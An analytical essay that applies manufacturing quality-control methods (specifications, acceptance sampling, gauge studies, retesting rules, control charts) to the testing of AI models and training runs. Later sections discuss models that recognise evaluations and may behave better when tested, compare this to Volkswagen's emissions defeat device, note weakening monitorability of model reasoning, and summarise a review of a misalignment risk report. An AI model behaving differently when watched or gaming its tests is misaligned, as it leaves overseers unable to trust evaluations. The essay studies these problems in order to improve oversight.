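Partitioning test data leaves few cases in each group. Five types of pedestrian, four kinds of weather and three of lighting make 60 groups, so 1,000 test cases leave about 17 for each. If a detector finds all 17 pedestrians in a group, we can be 95% confident only that it would find at least about 84% of such pedestrians. A developer therefore has to choose a few groups based on risk and collect extra cases for those.

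Searching for weak groups after the test is also useful, and Santhanam describes tools that divide data into slices to find those where a model underperforms. But a poor slice is not automatically a nonconformity. The 88 missed fractures form a slice with a sensitivity of zero, and any imperfect model has a slice like it. A group is meaningful if the company could describe it without first looking at the errors, as it could with "children". The company can then write a requirement for that group and test the classifier on new images.

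### Behaviour that nobody specified

Suppose engineers find that the classifier relies partly on the make of the scanner, because the trauma unit that sees most of the fractures has its own machine. It meets its required sensitivity on all the named scanners. Nobody required it to ignore the scanner's make, because nobody expected it to use that information. On a literal reading, this is not a nonconformity, because it breaches no requirement. Large language models have many more unexpected behaviours of this kind, since fine-tuning for one narrow task can change how they behave in unrelated ones.

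A requirement can be unstated. ISO's definition includes needs that are "generally implied or obligatory" as well as stated ones, where "generally implied" means implied by custom or common practice. A pump that catches fire is therefore nonconforming even if no specification prohibits it. ISO 13485 similarly requires manufacturers to determine requirements that customers did not state but that are necessary for the intended use, "as known".

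Implied requirements rest on custom, so they are least useful for the newest kinds of behaviour. A chatbot that threatens its user clearly breaks an implied requirement, but there is no settled practice for judging one that flatters its user slightly too much. The words "as known" also excuse a maker who could not have foreseen the behaviour.

Road-vehicle standards distinguish two reasons a driver-assistance system may fail to brake for a pedestrian. A loose camera cable causes a malfunction, which falls under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. If every part works but low sun washes out the picture, the sun has exposed a "functional insufficiency", the subject of ISO 21448 (2022). The insufficiency can lie in the system's performance or in its specification, and a particular condition, here the sun, triggers the hazardous behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers both kinds of problem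 for AI components in road vehicles.

Under ISO 21448, engineers can therefore judge a system unsafe even if it meets its specification, and they can count an incomplete specification as one of its faults. They reduce known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use, perhaps by switching it off when the sun is low. They also look for unknown hazardous situations through analysis, simulation and driving. In these terms, the classifier's reliance on the scanner is a performance insufficiency only if it could lead to missed fractures, for example when a hospital buys a new machine.

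The approach requires a hazard, so it helps little with behaviour that is merely unwelcome. Engineers also have to decide how much risk may remain, which they often express as a rate, such as collisions per million hours of driving. This is harder for a general chatbot, which people use for almost anything, than for a car, which has a limited range of roads and conditions to consider.

Under American device regulation, only some reporting duties depend on whether a wrong output counts as a malfunction. The FDA's reporting rule defines a malfunction as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended", and the specifications include every claim on the label. One missed fracture does not contradict a label that claims 90% sensitivity, but one could still argue that a device for finding fractures has not performed as intended when it misses one. The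 company must report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, whether or not the miss was a malfunction, and the rule expressly counts inadequate design among the ways a device can contribute. If a miss harmed nobody, the company has to report it only if it was a malfunction and a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

### Developers' behaviour documents as requirements

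A general-purpose chatbot has no label stating its sensitivity, and the closest thing it has to a specification is the kind of document Chan's example came from, usually called a model spec. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Manufacturers write requirements so that people can tell whether a product is defective. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says its Spec is partly for the same purpose, since a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

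Parts of the Spec can serve this purpose. A few hard rules bind the model whatever a user or developer asks. Most of the rest are defaults, which people can override. For example, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, but insulting a user unprompted would be a violation. An inspector therefore needs the whole conversation to judge whether a reply violates a default.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of whether models follow its Model Spec, which consist of 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses from the text-only parts. In one, the developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Only a single haiku complies. Two people grading independently would agree on this, and a simple program could probably do most of the grading.

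Few clauses are so easy to judge. For each response, another model reads the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric for that case, then gives a score from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the response complies if the median score is at least 6. Guo and Wolfe say that in theory the Spec should be enough without the rubrics, but that the rubrics make the grading more accurate. The clauses evidently leave some room for interpretation, at least for an automated grader.

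GPT-4o, the oldest model, complied in 72% of cases, and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 87%, about a dozen fewer answers than GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the cases are not weighted by importance or by how often they occur in real use. A lapse in tone can therefore lower the score as much as a dangerous answer. Each clause was also tested with fewer than three conversations on average, too few to judge any one clause with much confidence. Chan similarly argues that an adherence rate of 95%, or a gap between 95% and 98%, may not mean much. OpenAI has not stated what rate would be good enough, so there is no standard to compare the 87% with.

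Other parts of the Spec require judgement throughout. In its guidance on side effects, OpenAI asked models to minimise irreversible actions, keep their actions proportionate and avoid bad surprises, while balancing these aims against finishing the task quickly. A model that deletes 40 old files to make room for a backup may have done well or badly. The current Spec, dated 29 October 2026, groups its guidance under five values, including care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as attending to the people affected, following relevant norms and doing reliable work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models should exercise good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. This partly addresses the problem of unspecified behaviour, because any bad judgement now falls short of OpenAI's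 written guidance, but the grader must still decide which judgements are bad.

Requirements that need judgement are common in factories too. Inspectors of car paint or leather cannot measure "no objectionable scratches", so they compare each piece with limit samples, real specimens of the worst scratch that may pass. Supervisors then have several inspectors grade the same pieces to see whether they agree. OpenAI similarly wants one reader to be able to write an answer that another will recognise as clearly following or breaking its guidelines. In place of limit samples, it uses example conversations with good and bad replies. When a user asks for a business plan for a new tobacco company, for instance, the good reply simply provides one, while the bad reply opens with a demand for an ethical justification.

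A limit sample is useful only if it is close to the boundary between acceptable and defective. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the October changes, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If that is right, two graders could agree on every published example and still disagree on the difficult cases.

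Anthropic relies on judgement more openly. The constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, which an inspector could treat as item requirements. Most of the rest describes the character and values Anthropic hopes Claude will have. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision probably widened the gap. Even a fairly definite instruction in the constitution can require judgement. Chan cites the one to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions, but sending an email is irreversible, so an inspector would have to decide which actions the instruction covers. A panel could judge whether Claude acted as a wise person would have. That might be useful, but it would be closer to a device maker's check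 on whether users' needs were met than to an inspection against a drawing.

These documents also differ from factory requirements in their timing. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to be up to about three months ahead of its models, and acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully comply. A manufacturer that shipped pumps that did not fully meet their requirements would need a concession for each departure. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model something contrary to the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is reasonable if the rule was wrong, but it is also the easiest way to remove a nonconformity, so a quality auditor would want to see the reason recorded before the change.

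The specification also changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that a revision on 18 August 2026, ten weeks before the October one, changed the guidance on false premises and on conversations with teenagers. In October, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI moved the control of side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can. The same action by the same model could then fail under the September text and pass under the November one. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that some of the apparent improvement between generations comes from marking older models against newer rules. Manufacturers use document control to tie each product to the revision of the specification in force when they released it, and a developer could do the same with almost no effort.

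Chan worries that publishing adherence figures might make the specs worse. Developers under pressure to show good numbers could write vaguer clauses, or leave out behaviour they expect their models to get wrong. A supplier of machined parts is less able to do this, because the customer's drawing usually specifies the tolerance.

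## Inspection: what tests can show about a trained model

When a requirement sets a rate, such as "at least 90% of fractures", testers have to estimate the actual rate from a limited number of tests. Armies had the same problem with bullets, because testing every bullet in a delivery would use them all up. During the Second World War, American inspectors therefore fired a small random sample and accepted or refused the rest based on the results.

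### Accepting a lot from a sample

In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a sample of items from a lot, which is a quantity of product that the customer accepts or rejects as a whole. In the simplest plan in SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans*, the inspector draws the sample at random, counts the nonconforming items, and accepts the lot if the count is no higher than a fixed acceptance number.

Either decision can be wrong. The producer's risk is the chance that a good lot fails, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a bad lot passes. If a share *p* of a large lot is nonconforming, the sample has *n* items and the acceptance number is *c*, then

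P(accept) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to *c*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose the two sides agree that 1% nonconforming is good and 5% is bad, and the inspector tests 100 items and allows two failures. A 1% lot then passes 92% of the time, so the producer's risk is 8%. A 5% lot passes 12% of the time. Changing the acceptance number alone would lower one risk and raise the other. To lower both, the inspector has to test more items: with 200 items and five allowed failures, the risks fall to about 2% and 6%.

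SAS also describes double sampling, in which an inspector accepts the lot if the first sample has few defects, rejects it if there are many, and takes a second sample if the number falls in between. The X-ray company whose classifier missed 88 of 1,000 fractures could have used such a plan. Testing another 1,000 images would then have been a planned step, and the company would have worked out its effect on both risks beforehand.

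These calculations assume that the inspector samples at random from the items customers will use and that measuring an item does not change it, and both assumptions usually hold for bolts.

### Drawing cases at random

Unlike a lot of bolts, which already exists when the inspector arrives, a model's lot is the answers it will give after release, and these depend on what users send. The X-ray company can approximate a random sample by drawing from last year's images, as long as its hospitals keep the same scanners and kinds of patient. It also needs to know which images show a fracture. If it uses only confirmed cases, it may leave out fractures that everybody missed, which are probably the hardest to detect.

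Representative test cases are harder to collect for chatbots. A developer can replay old conversations to a new model, but the user's later messages were replies to the old model and may not fit the new model's answers. If the model can send emails or delete files, the developer also has to build a simulated environment for testing. Most evaluations therefore use cases written for the test, often to be difficult. Difficult cases help find faults, but the failure rate on them does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. A model could fail 20% of trick questions but only 0.01% of ordinary ones.

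Weighting can partly correct the distortion caused by testing some kinds of conversation more heavily than others. Suppose 0.1% of conversations concern drug doses, and the model fails 2% of those and 0.01% of all others. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.012%. The developer can test the dose questions heavily and still estimate the overall rate realistically, provided it knows how common each kind of conversation is and has sampled fairly within each kind. Weighting can't account for kinds of conversation that nobody has thought of.

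### Failures too rare to see

The calculation for sterilised devices also applies to models. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 million uses would produce about 100,000 failures.

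The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it. A model that never fails would give the same clean result, and one that fails once in a million uses almost always would too. The developer cannot tell either of these from a much worse model. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure, three times the number of uses.

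Trials that are not independent weaken the result further. Suppose the developer writes 100 prompts and runs each one 30 times, for 3,000 trials. If the model handles a given prompt the same way every time, only 100 of those trials are independent, and the limit rises to about 3%. Because rerunning a prompt takes much less work than writing a new one, a large number of trials may cover very few situations.

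A few thousand trials are often better used to search for failures deliberately than to sample prompts at random. Testers write the prompts they think most likely to cause trouble, much as sterilisation engineers put the most resistant spores where steam reaches last. This can reveal faults that random sampling would probably miss. Finding none is reassuring, but developers can't estimate a failure rate from that result, because nobody knows how the testers' prompts compare in difficulty with the worst that users will send.

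After release, ordinary use soon provides far more trials than any test, though a manufacturer of sterile devices could never collect its evidence this way. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Such use provides good evidence about failures that people would notice and report, but poor evidence about a subtle error in a long calculation.

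### Checking the gauge

A factory that gets strange readings should suspect the gauge as well as the parts. Measurement system analysis separates the variation between parts from the variation that measuring adds. In the study that JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026) outlines, several operators each measure every part several times. Differences between one operator's readings of the same part show the gauge's repeatability, and differences between operators show its reproducibility. If the sources are independent, their variances add:

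σ²(observed) = σ²(parts) + σ²(repeatability) + σ²(reproducibility)

A benchmark is a standard set of questions with a scoring rule. In a benchmark test, the model corresponds to the part being measured, and the questions, the software that runs them and the grader together make up the gauge. Running the benchmark again on the same weights tests repeatability, since a language model's answers vary between runs. Having another team run it with its own software and grader tests reproducibility.

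Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. A model always gets 350 right, always gets 50 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 100, so its average score is 80%. Only those 100 questions vary between runs, so the score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25) = 5 answers, or 1 percentage point. The usual formula for a sample of 500 gives a larger standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points, because it also covers the variation from which questions were chosen for the benchmark. Averaging ten runs would reduce the run-to-run error from 1 point to 0.3, but the error from question selection would remain about 1.5 points. If the score is meant to estimate performance on questions outside the benchmark, a developer that publishes the spread of its reruns as the uncertainty leaves out the larger source of error.

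Testing two models on the same questions makes it easier to detect a difference between them. Suppose exactly one model is right on 50 of the 500 questions, model A on 32 of these and model B on 18. A leads by 14 answers, or 2.8 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. But because the models did equally well on the other 450 questions, only these 50 contribute to the standard error, which is √50/500, or about 1.4 points. The lead is about twice that. The developer can calculate this only if it keeps the result for each question as well as the total.

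People treat benchmark figures as more precise than they are. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. One of the measure's main creators, writing for METR (2026), said that many people overstated the precision of the measurements, although the core results held up.

Graders add their own errors. ASTM, a standards body, notes that engineers often call reproducibility "appraiser variation", after the people who do the measuring. When a chatbot is being tested, the appraiser is often another model. Suppose two automated graders mark the same 1,000 answers, each fails 100 of them, and they agree on 92% of the answers. Only 60 answers then fail with both graders. Two graders that each failed 10% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.92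 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

A grader's errors distort the measured violation rate more when violations are rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers break a rule, a grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers will flag 90 real violations and 999 false ones. The developer will measure a violation rate of 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. People can recheck the flagged answers and discard the false alarms. Finding the ten missed violations is more work, because someone has to check a sample of the answers the grader passed.

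NIST's *Gauge R & R studies* also covers stability and bias. An automated grader that prefers long answers is biased, and every rerun will repeat the error. Stability is a concern whenever the developer replaces the grader with a newer model, because the old and new scores are not comparable unless both graders have marked some of the same stored answers.

OpenAI's test of whether its models follow the Model Spec takes the median of five scores from the same grader, which improves repeatability but not reproducibility. Drug laboratories also combine repeated readings. Under the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), they should set the number of readings and the maximum spread between them in advance, and should not use a set that exceeds that limit. OpenAI's rule would count scores of 1, 1, 6, 7 and 7 as compliant because their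 median is 6, whereas a drug chemist would have to stop and investigate why the readings were that far apart.

### Testing into compliance

The FDA wrote this guidance mainly to tell laboratories what to do when a drug fails a test. Its inspectors had found firms that repeated a test until it passed and then disregarded the failures, which the agency calls "testing into compliance". Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007) connects the FDA's warning against this practice with a 1993 court case against Barr Laboratories.

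Under the guidance, the laboratory first checks the solutions it kept, the instrument and the calculations for its own mistakes. If it finds a clear error, the retest replaces the first result, but the laboratory keeps the original data and records what went wrong. If it finds none, it has no scientific reason to prefer a later passing result, and it must report every result. A written procedure sets the maximum number of retests, and nobody may change that number after seeing results.

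Averaging does not get around this. Suppose a drug must contain 90 to 110% of the labelled amount. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, which is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm the failure. Results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but they more likely mean that the measurements are unreliable. But a failed test does not always mean the batch must be rejected. In another of the FDA's examples, the first result is 89.5 and seven retests are all close to 99. If a full investigation finds nothing wrong with the batch or the process, the firm might reasonably release the batch.

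Much of this applies directly to evaluations. A developer whose model fails a safety test should check whether the testing software cut off the answers or the grader misread them. But engineers may look for such errors only when a score disappoints them. Faults that raise scores will then go uncorrected, and the published results will be too high even though every correction was justified. Checking a random sample of good results just as thoroughly would address this.

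Retraining with a new seed until a model passes is the nearest counterpart to testing into compliance, but it is not quite the same. A retest measures the same drug again. A new seed produces a different model, which may really be better, and a drug maker is free to destroy a bad batch and sell the next one. What the two practices share is that false passes accumulate. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing, and a developer independently tests ten unacceptable models, the chance that at least one passes is

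1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The developer can bring this back to about 5% by making the test strict enough that an unacceptable model passes only 0.5% of the time. A buyer who sees only the winning model's result cannot tell that the adjustment was necessary. The same thing can happen with checkpoints and fine-tuning runs, and even a developer that can afford only one pretraining run has many of those.

Choosing the model with the best test score also tends to overstate its performance. Suppose the X-ray company trains ten classifiers with different seeds. Their true sensitivities average 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the test adds independent error with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The ten scores will have a standard deviation of about 1.03 points. The best of ten usually lands about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will score around 91.6%. On average,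 only 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.9²), or 24%, of its 1.6-point lead over the average comes from higher true sensitivity, so its true sensitivity is probably about 90.4%.

Picking the best seed helps a little, and there is nothing wrong with doing it, but the company should not report the score it used to pick the model. It should test the chosen model once more on new images and publish that result, together with the number of models it trained. The final test is enough for someone deciding whether to use this classifier, but anyone relying on the company to retrain it every year also needs the other nine results, because a training procedure that produces one acceptable model in ten would fail process validation.

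### Using the same test again

Repeated use can make a benchmark overstate a model's quality, a problem that a steel gauge does not have. Engineers check the score, change the training recipe and check again, so information about the test gradually enters the model even if no test question enters the training data. Suppose they try 100 changes, none of which makes a difference. With the 1-point rerun error from the earlier example, the best of the 100 will still score about 2.5 points above the average. If they adopt that change and then try another 100 like these, they can report steady progress for a long time without improving the model.

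Training on the answers is a more direct problem. METR's time-horizon measure draws partly on HCAST, a collection of software and research tasks. According to *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, about 34% of HCAST tasks (64) have public solutions, which are almost certainly in the training data of leading models. It is unclear how many of those tasks are among the 97 that METR used. A model trained on a task's solution may complete the task without having the skill the task was supposed to measure.

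The usual defence is to keep some test cases secret and use them rarely. The FDA's rule about retests would fit well here. A developer could decide in advance how many times it may use the secret set, and replace the set when it reaches that limit. Replacing the set is expensive for X-rays because doctors have to label each new image, and the cost recurs for a company that wants approval to retrain its classifier repeatedly.

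### When the test changes the behaviour

Running an evaluation does not change a model's weights, whereas test-firing a bullet uses it up. But a model's behaviour depends on its input, so if the test inputs differ from those in ordinary use, the model may behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. This is the most serious difference between testing a recent language model and testing a pump, which delivers the same flow whether or not it is being inspected.

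Recent models often register that they may be under test, according to both *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the system cards that developers publish with new models. This does not show that models behave worse when they give no sign of suspecting a test, but a good result may reflect either how a model generally behaves or only how it behaves when it suspects one. Running more of the same tests will not separate these explanations, because a larger sample reduces only random error, which is all the arithmetic above covers.

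In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Researchers had already found high emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose and investigators could look for it in the code, whereas a model can become sensitive to tests without anyone intending it, and no specific line of code produces that sensitivity.

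Developers can copy the road test by making evaluations look more like real work, or by monitoring the model in use. Monitors read the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, which is also how testers often learn that a model suspects a test. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the institute's findings, conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

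### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Much may depend on these limits. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment roughly means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend.

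Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on more than inspection. It gives four reasons to think that the company's models do not have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed adversarially, the particular training these models received, and its assessment of the models themselves. Sterilisation engineers also combine evidence about a process with tests of the product, but they have a tested law connecting the two. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that models are aware of evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

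Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

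METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Their agreement with the rating is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it relies on the model's limited capabilities, and that reason will no longer hold when the next model is more capable.

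In acceptance-sampling terms, the reviewers doubted that Anthropic knew its consumer's risk, the chance that a dangerous model would have passed. METR had raised a similar doubt in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Factories can measure this risk by slipping parts with known defects into the inspection line and counting how many the inspectors catch. A developer can likewise train models with known faults and give them to its testers without saying which models are faulty. A high catch rate would be evidence that the risk is low, though planted faults may be easier to find than unintended ones.

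## Variation: ordinary noise and assignable causes in training runs

When a company retrains an X-ray classifier with a new seed, the score usually changes a little even if nothing has gone wrong. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart started from the observation that results vary by chance and concluded that this variation can be predictable. Santhanam called the outputs of learned functions statistical, and a sceptic can extend this to training and argue instead that a bad result may have no particular cause, because results vary by chance.

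Someone who writes the letter *a* twenty times makes a different shape each time, but all twenty are recognisably in the same handwriting. Shewhart called a process controlled if past experience lets people predict, within limits, how it will vary. A controlled process still varies, and it may not be good enough. For example, a training recipe whose classifiers always miss about 9% of fractures is controlled, but 9% may be too many.

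According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), Shewhart called common causes "chance causes" and special causes "assignable causes". Once engineers have eliminated the special causes, only a new process can reduce the variation further. A developer whose recipe steadily produces models with too many errors therefore has to change the recipe, but if one run falls far below the usual range, the developer should find out what was different about that run.

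Shewhart applied this to failure rates as well as measurements. In a year of inspections of two kinds of apparatus, both had an average defect rate of about 1%, and both reached 3.0% in their worst month. For type A that was 15 defects in 498 units, and for type B it was 3 in 99. If *p* is the average rate and *n* the number inspected, chance should nearly always keep a month's rate within

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

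The upper limit that month was about 2.5% for type A and 3.9% for type B, whose sample was much smaller. The same 3.0% rate was therefore a reason to look for trouble with type A but not with type B. A developer can apply this formula unchanged to a model's failure rate.

### Why reacting to noise makes things worse

Shraim's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes two mistakes that Shewhart identified. The first is treating common-cause variation as if it had a special cause, and the second is mistaking special-cause variation for common-cause variation. W. Edwards Deming called the first mistake tampering and devised an experiment to show the harm it does.

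The Deming Institute describes an experiment in which someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target on a sheet of paper and tries to improve the aim by moving the funnel. Suppose a fixed funnel scatters the marbles with variance σ². If the person moves the funnel after every drop to cancel the last miss, each marble misses the target by its own random error minus the previous marble's. The variance is then σ² + σ² = 2σ², twice that of a fixed funnel.

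Shraim had students fire a catapult at a target 80 inches away. The distances varied most when the students adjusted the catapult as they saw fit, and much less after they stopped it from moving during launch and agreed on one way to hold and release it. This was one small classroom experiment, but its result agrees with the arithmetic.

A less obvious form of tampering is changing the training recipe in response to one poor run. Suppose the company's latest classifier scores poorly by chance and the engineers lower the learning rate. The next run will probably score higher whether or not the change helped, because most runs are closer to the average than an unusually poor one. The engineers may then believe that a useless change worked and keep it. After several such changes, no two of the company's runs share the same recipe, so it can no longer measure the ordinary variation.

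Deming extended the warning to single faulty products: "A process may be stable, yet turn out faulty items and mistakes." By this standard, a developer who edits the training data after every wrong answer is tampering if the error rate is stable. The developer still has to deal with the consequences of each error, and can collect many errors and use them to improve the recipe, as the students improved the catapult.

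### A control chart for ten seeds

A control chart has a centre line at the average and a limit on either side, which Shewhart set three standard deviations from the centre. If the variation follows a normal curve, about one point in 370 from a stable process will fall outside the limits. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, Shewhart chose three mainly from experience, because it roughly balanced the cost of false alarms against that of missing real faults. A developer for whom a missed fault is very expensive could reasonably use narrower limits.

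Suppose a developer trains the same small model ten times, changing only the seed, and tests each on the same benchmark. In order, the scores are 71.2, 70.8, 71.5, 70.9, 71.1, 71.4, 70.7, 71.3, 71.0 and 71.1, with a mean of 71.1.

When a process produces one value at a time, engineers often estimate the spread from the moving range, which is the size of the change from each value to the next. Here the nine changes average 0.433. For independent values from a normal curve, the average difference between two neighbours is 1.128 standard deviations, a constant listed in the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*. The estimated standard deviation is therefore 0.433/1.128 = 0.384, and the limits are

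71.1 ± 3 × 0.384, or about 69.9 to 72.3

An eleventh run that scores 70.3 is the worst so far, but it is within the limits and needs no investigation. A run that scores 69.0 is more than five standard deviations below the mean, so the developer should check whether the program read some data twice, a chip returned wrong sums, or someone changed a software version.

The verdict on 70.3 is uncertain because it depends on how the spread is estimated. Moving ranges are useful when a process may drift during the baseline period, but these scores zigzag, which makes the ranges large. If the developer trained all ten models at once, their order means nothing and the ordinary standard deviation is a better estimate. It is 0.26, which puts the lower limit at about 70.3. That estimate is itself imprecise because it comes from only ten runs, and the scores are consistent with a true standard deviation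 anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.47. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) gives a standard guideline of 100 to 125 observations for setting up a chart. The run at 69.0 would be outside the limits by either calculation.

A process can also change without any point leaving the limits. NIST gives the example of 25 points above the centre line, followed by five below it. Shewhart suggested treating seven or more consecutive points on one side of the line as a warning. If the next seven models all scored between 70.6 and 71.0, no single score would be unusual, but the average would probably have fallen. Adding such rules catches more changes but also causes more false alarms.

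### How much training runs vary

Repeated runs can show whether a training process is repeatable enough for a control chart, and researchers have now done a fair number of them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set discussed here, with 50 pretraining runs covering ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The text collection and settings stayed the same, and the seed changed the initial weights and the make-up of the batches.

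Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size, using four tasks on which every model beat random guessing. They found only two, both of models with 410 million weights. Each had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error.

A three-standard-deviation rule would have found neither. In a group of ten values, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the group's own average, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. Developers therefore need limits from earlier runs to judge a new one. It is also unclear whether the spikes count as a special cause. They affected two of the ten largest models. If a recipe regularly spikes in a fifth of its runs, spikes are part of its ordinary variation, and the developer should change the recipe.

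*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tried to separate the sources of variation by training a model of 300 million weights five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two sources were independent and additive, the first figure would have been √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. Five runs per condition give only rough estimates, but the results suggest that either source alone can produce most of the variation. A developer who fixes the data order may therefore gain very little, whereas a factory that standardises one of two independent sources can expect less variation.

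Noise in fine-tuning can be large relative to the differences developers care about. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with only the seed changed, and had each model always pick its most probable next token so that sampling added no noise. The selection of the 1,000 benchmark questions implied an error of ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The project had previously compared recipes using one run each, and had reported differences too small to distinguish from this noise.

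Repeating runs can also confirm that a difference is real. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of preparing web text by training a model of 400 million weights five times on each. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every run on the better text scored higher than every run on the other. The paper measured this variation only at the smallest model size because pretraining is expensive.

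*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) likewise relied mainly on single runs. Its pretraining experiments at three billion weights used about 1.07 trillion tokens, so it ran three seeds only for the configuration most important to its conclusions. The main effect held up, but an improvement in verbatim recall appeared in two seeds and reversed in the third.

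These measurements suggest that variation in training can be characterised. Average scores in small-scale pretraining look stable enough to chart, and even the noisy fine-tuning result gives a usable spread. There is much less evidence for models of the size that large developers release.

### Models with the same score can behave differently

A stable average can hide variation in the behaviour that matters. In 2022, D'Amour and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but differ elsewhere. They trained models that were identical except for the seed and tested them under changed conditions. Classifiers of eye disease, for example, had similar accuracy on familiar images, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera not represented in the training data. The original test gave the developer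 no reason to prefer one model to another.

PolyPythias, by Van der Wal and colleagues, provides a milder example. It compared the answers of models that differed only in their seed and found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, two models chose the same option only about 62% of the time, although their accuracies were close. The X-ray company could similarly release a classifier each quarter that finds 91% of fractures but misses different ones each time, and a hospital that had learned the old model's weak points would have to learn new ones.

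*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared how well language models trained with three different seeds learned grammatical constructions under different configurations. Across 3,264 combinations of construction and configuration, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, but a tenth of the combinations had gaps of 0.160 or more. The constructions with the largest gaps also tended to have low accuracy, so a developer might expect the most variation in abilities that a model has only partly learned.

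A single chart of overall accuracy would therefore leave out a good deal. The developer can chart important subgroups and behaviours separately, such as sensitivity to children's fractures, but each needs its own baseline.

### Many scores, few runs and changing recipes

A large language model may have dozens of benchmark scores. If 40 scores were independent and each had its own control chart with three-standard-deviation limits, about 10% of normal runs would have at least one score outside its limits. But the scores are correlated, so a combination of scores can be unusual even when each score is within its limits.

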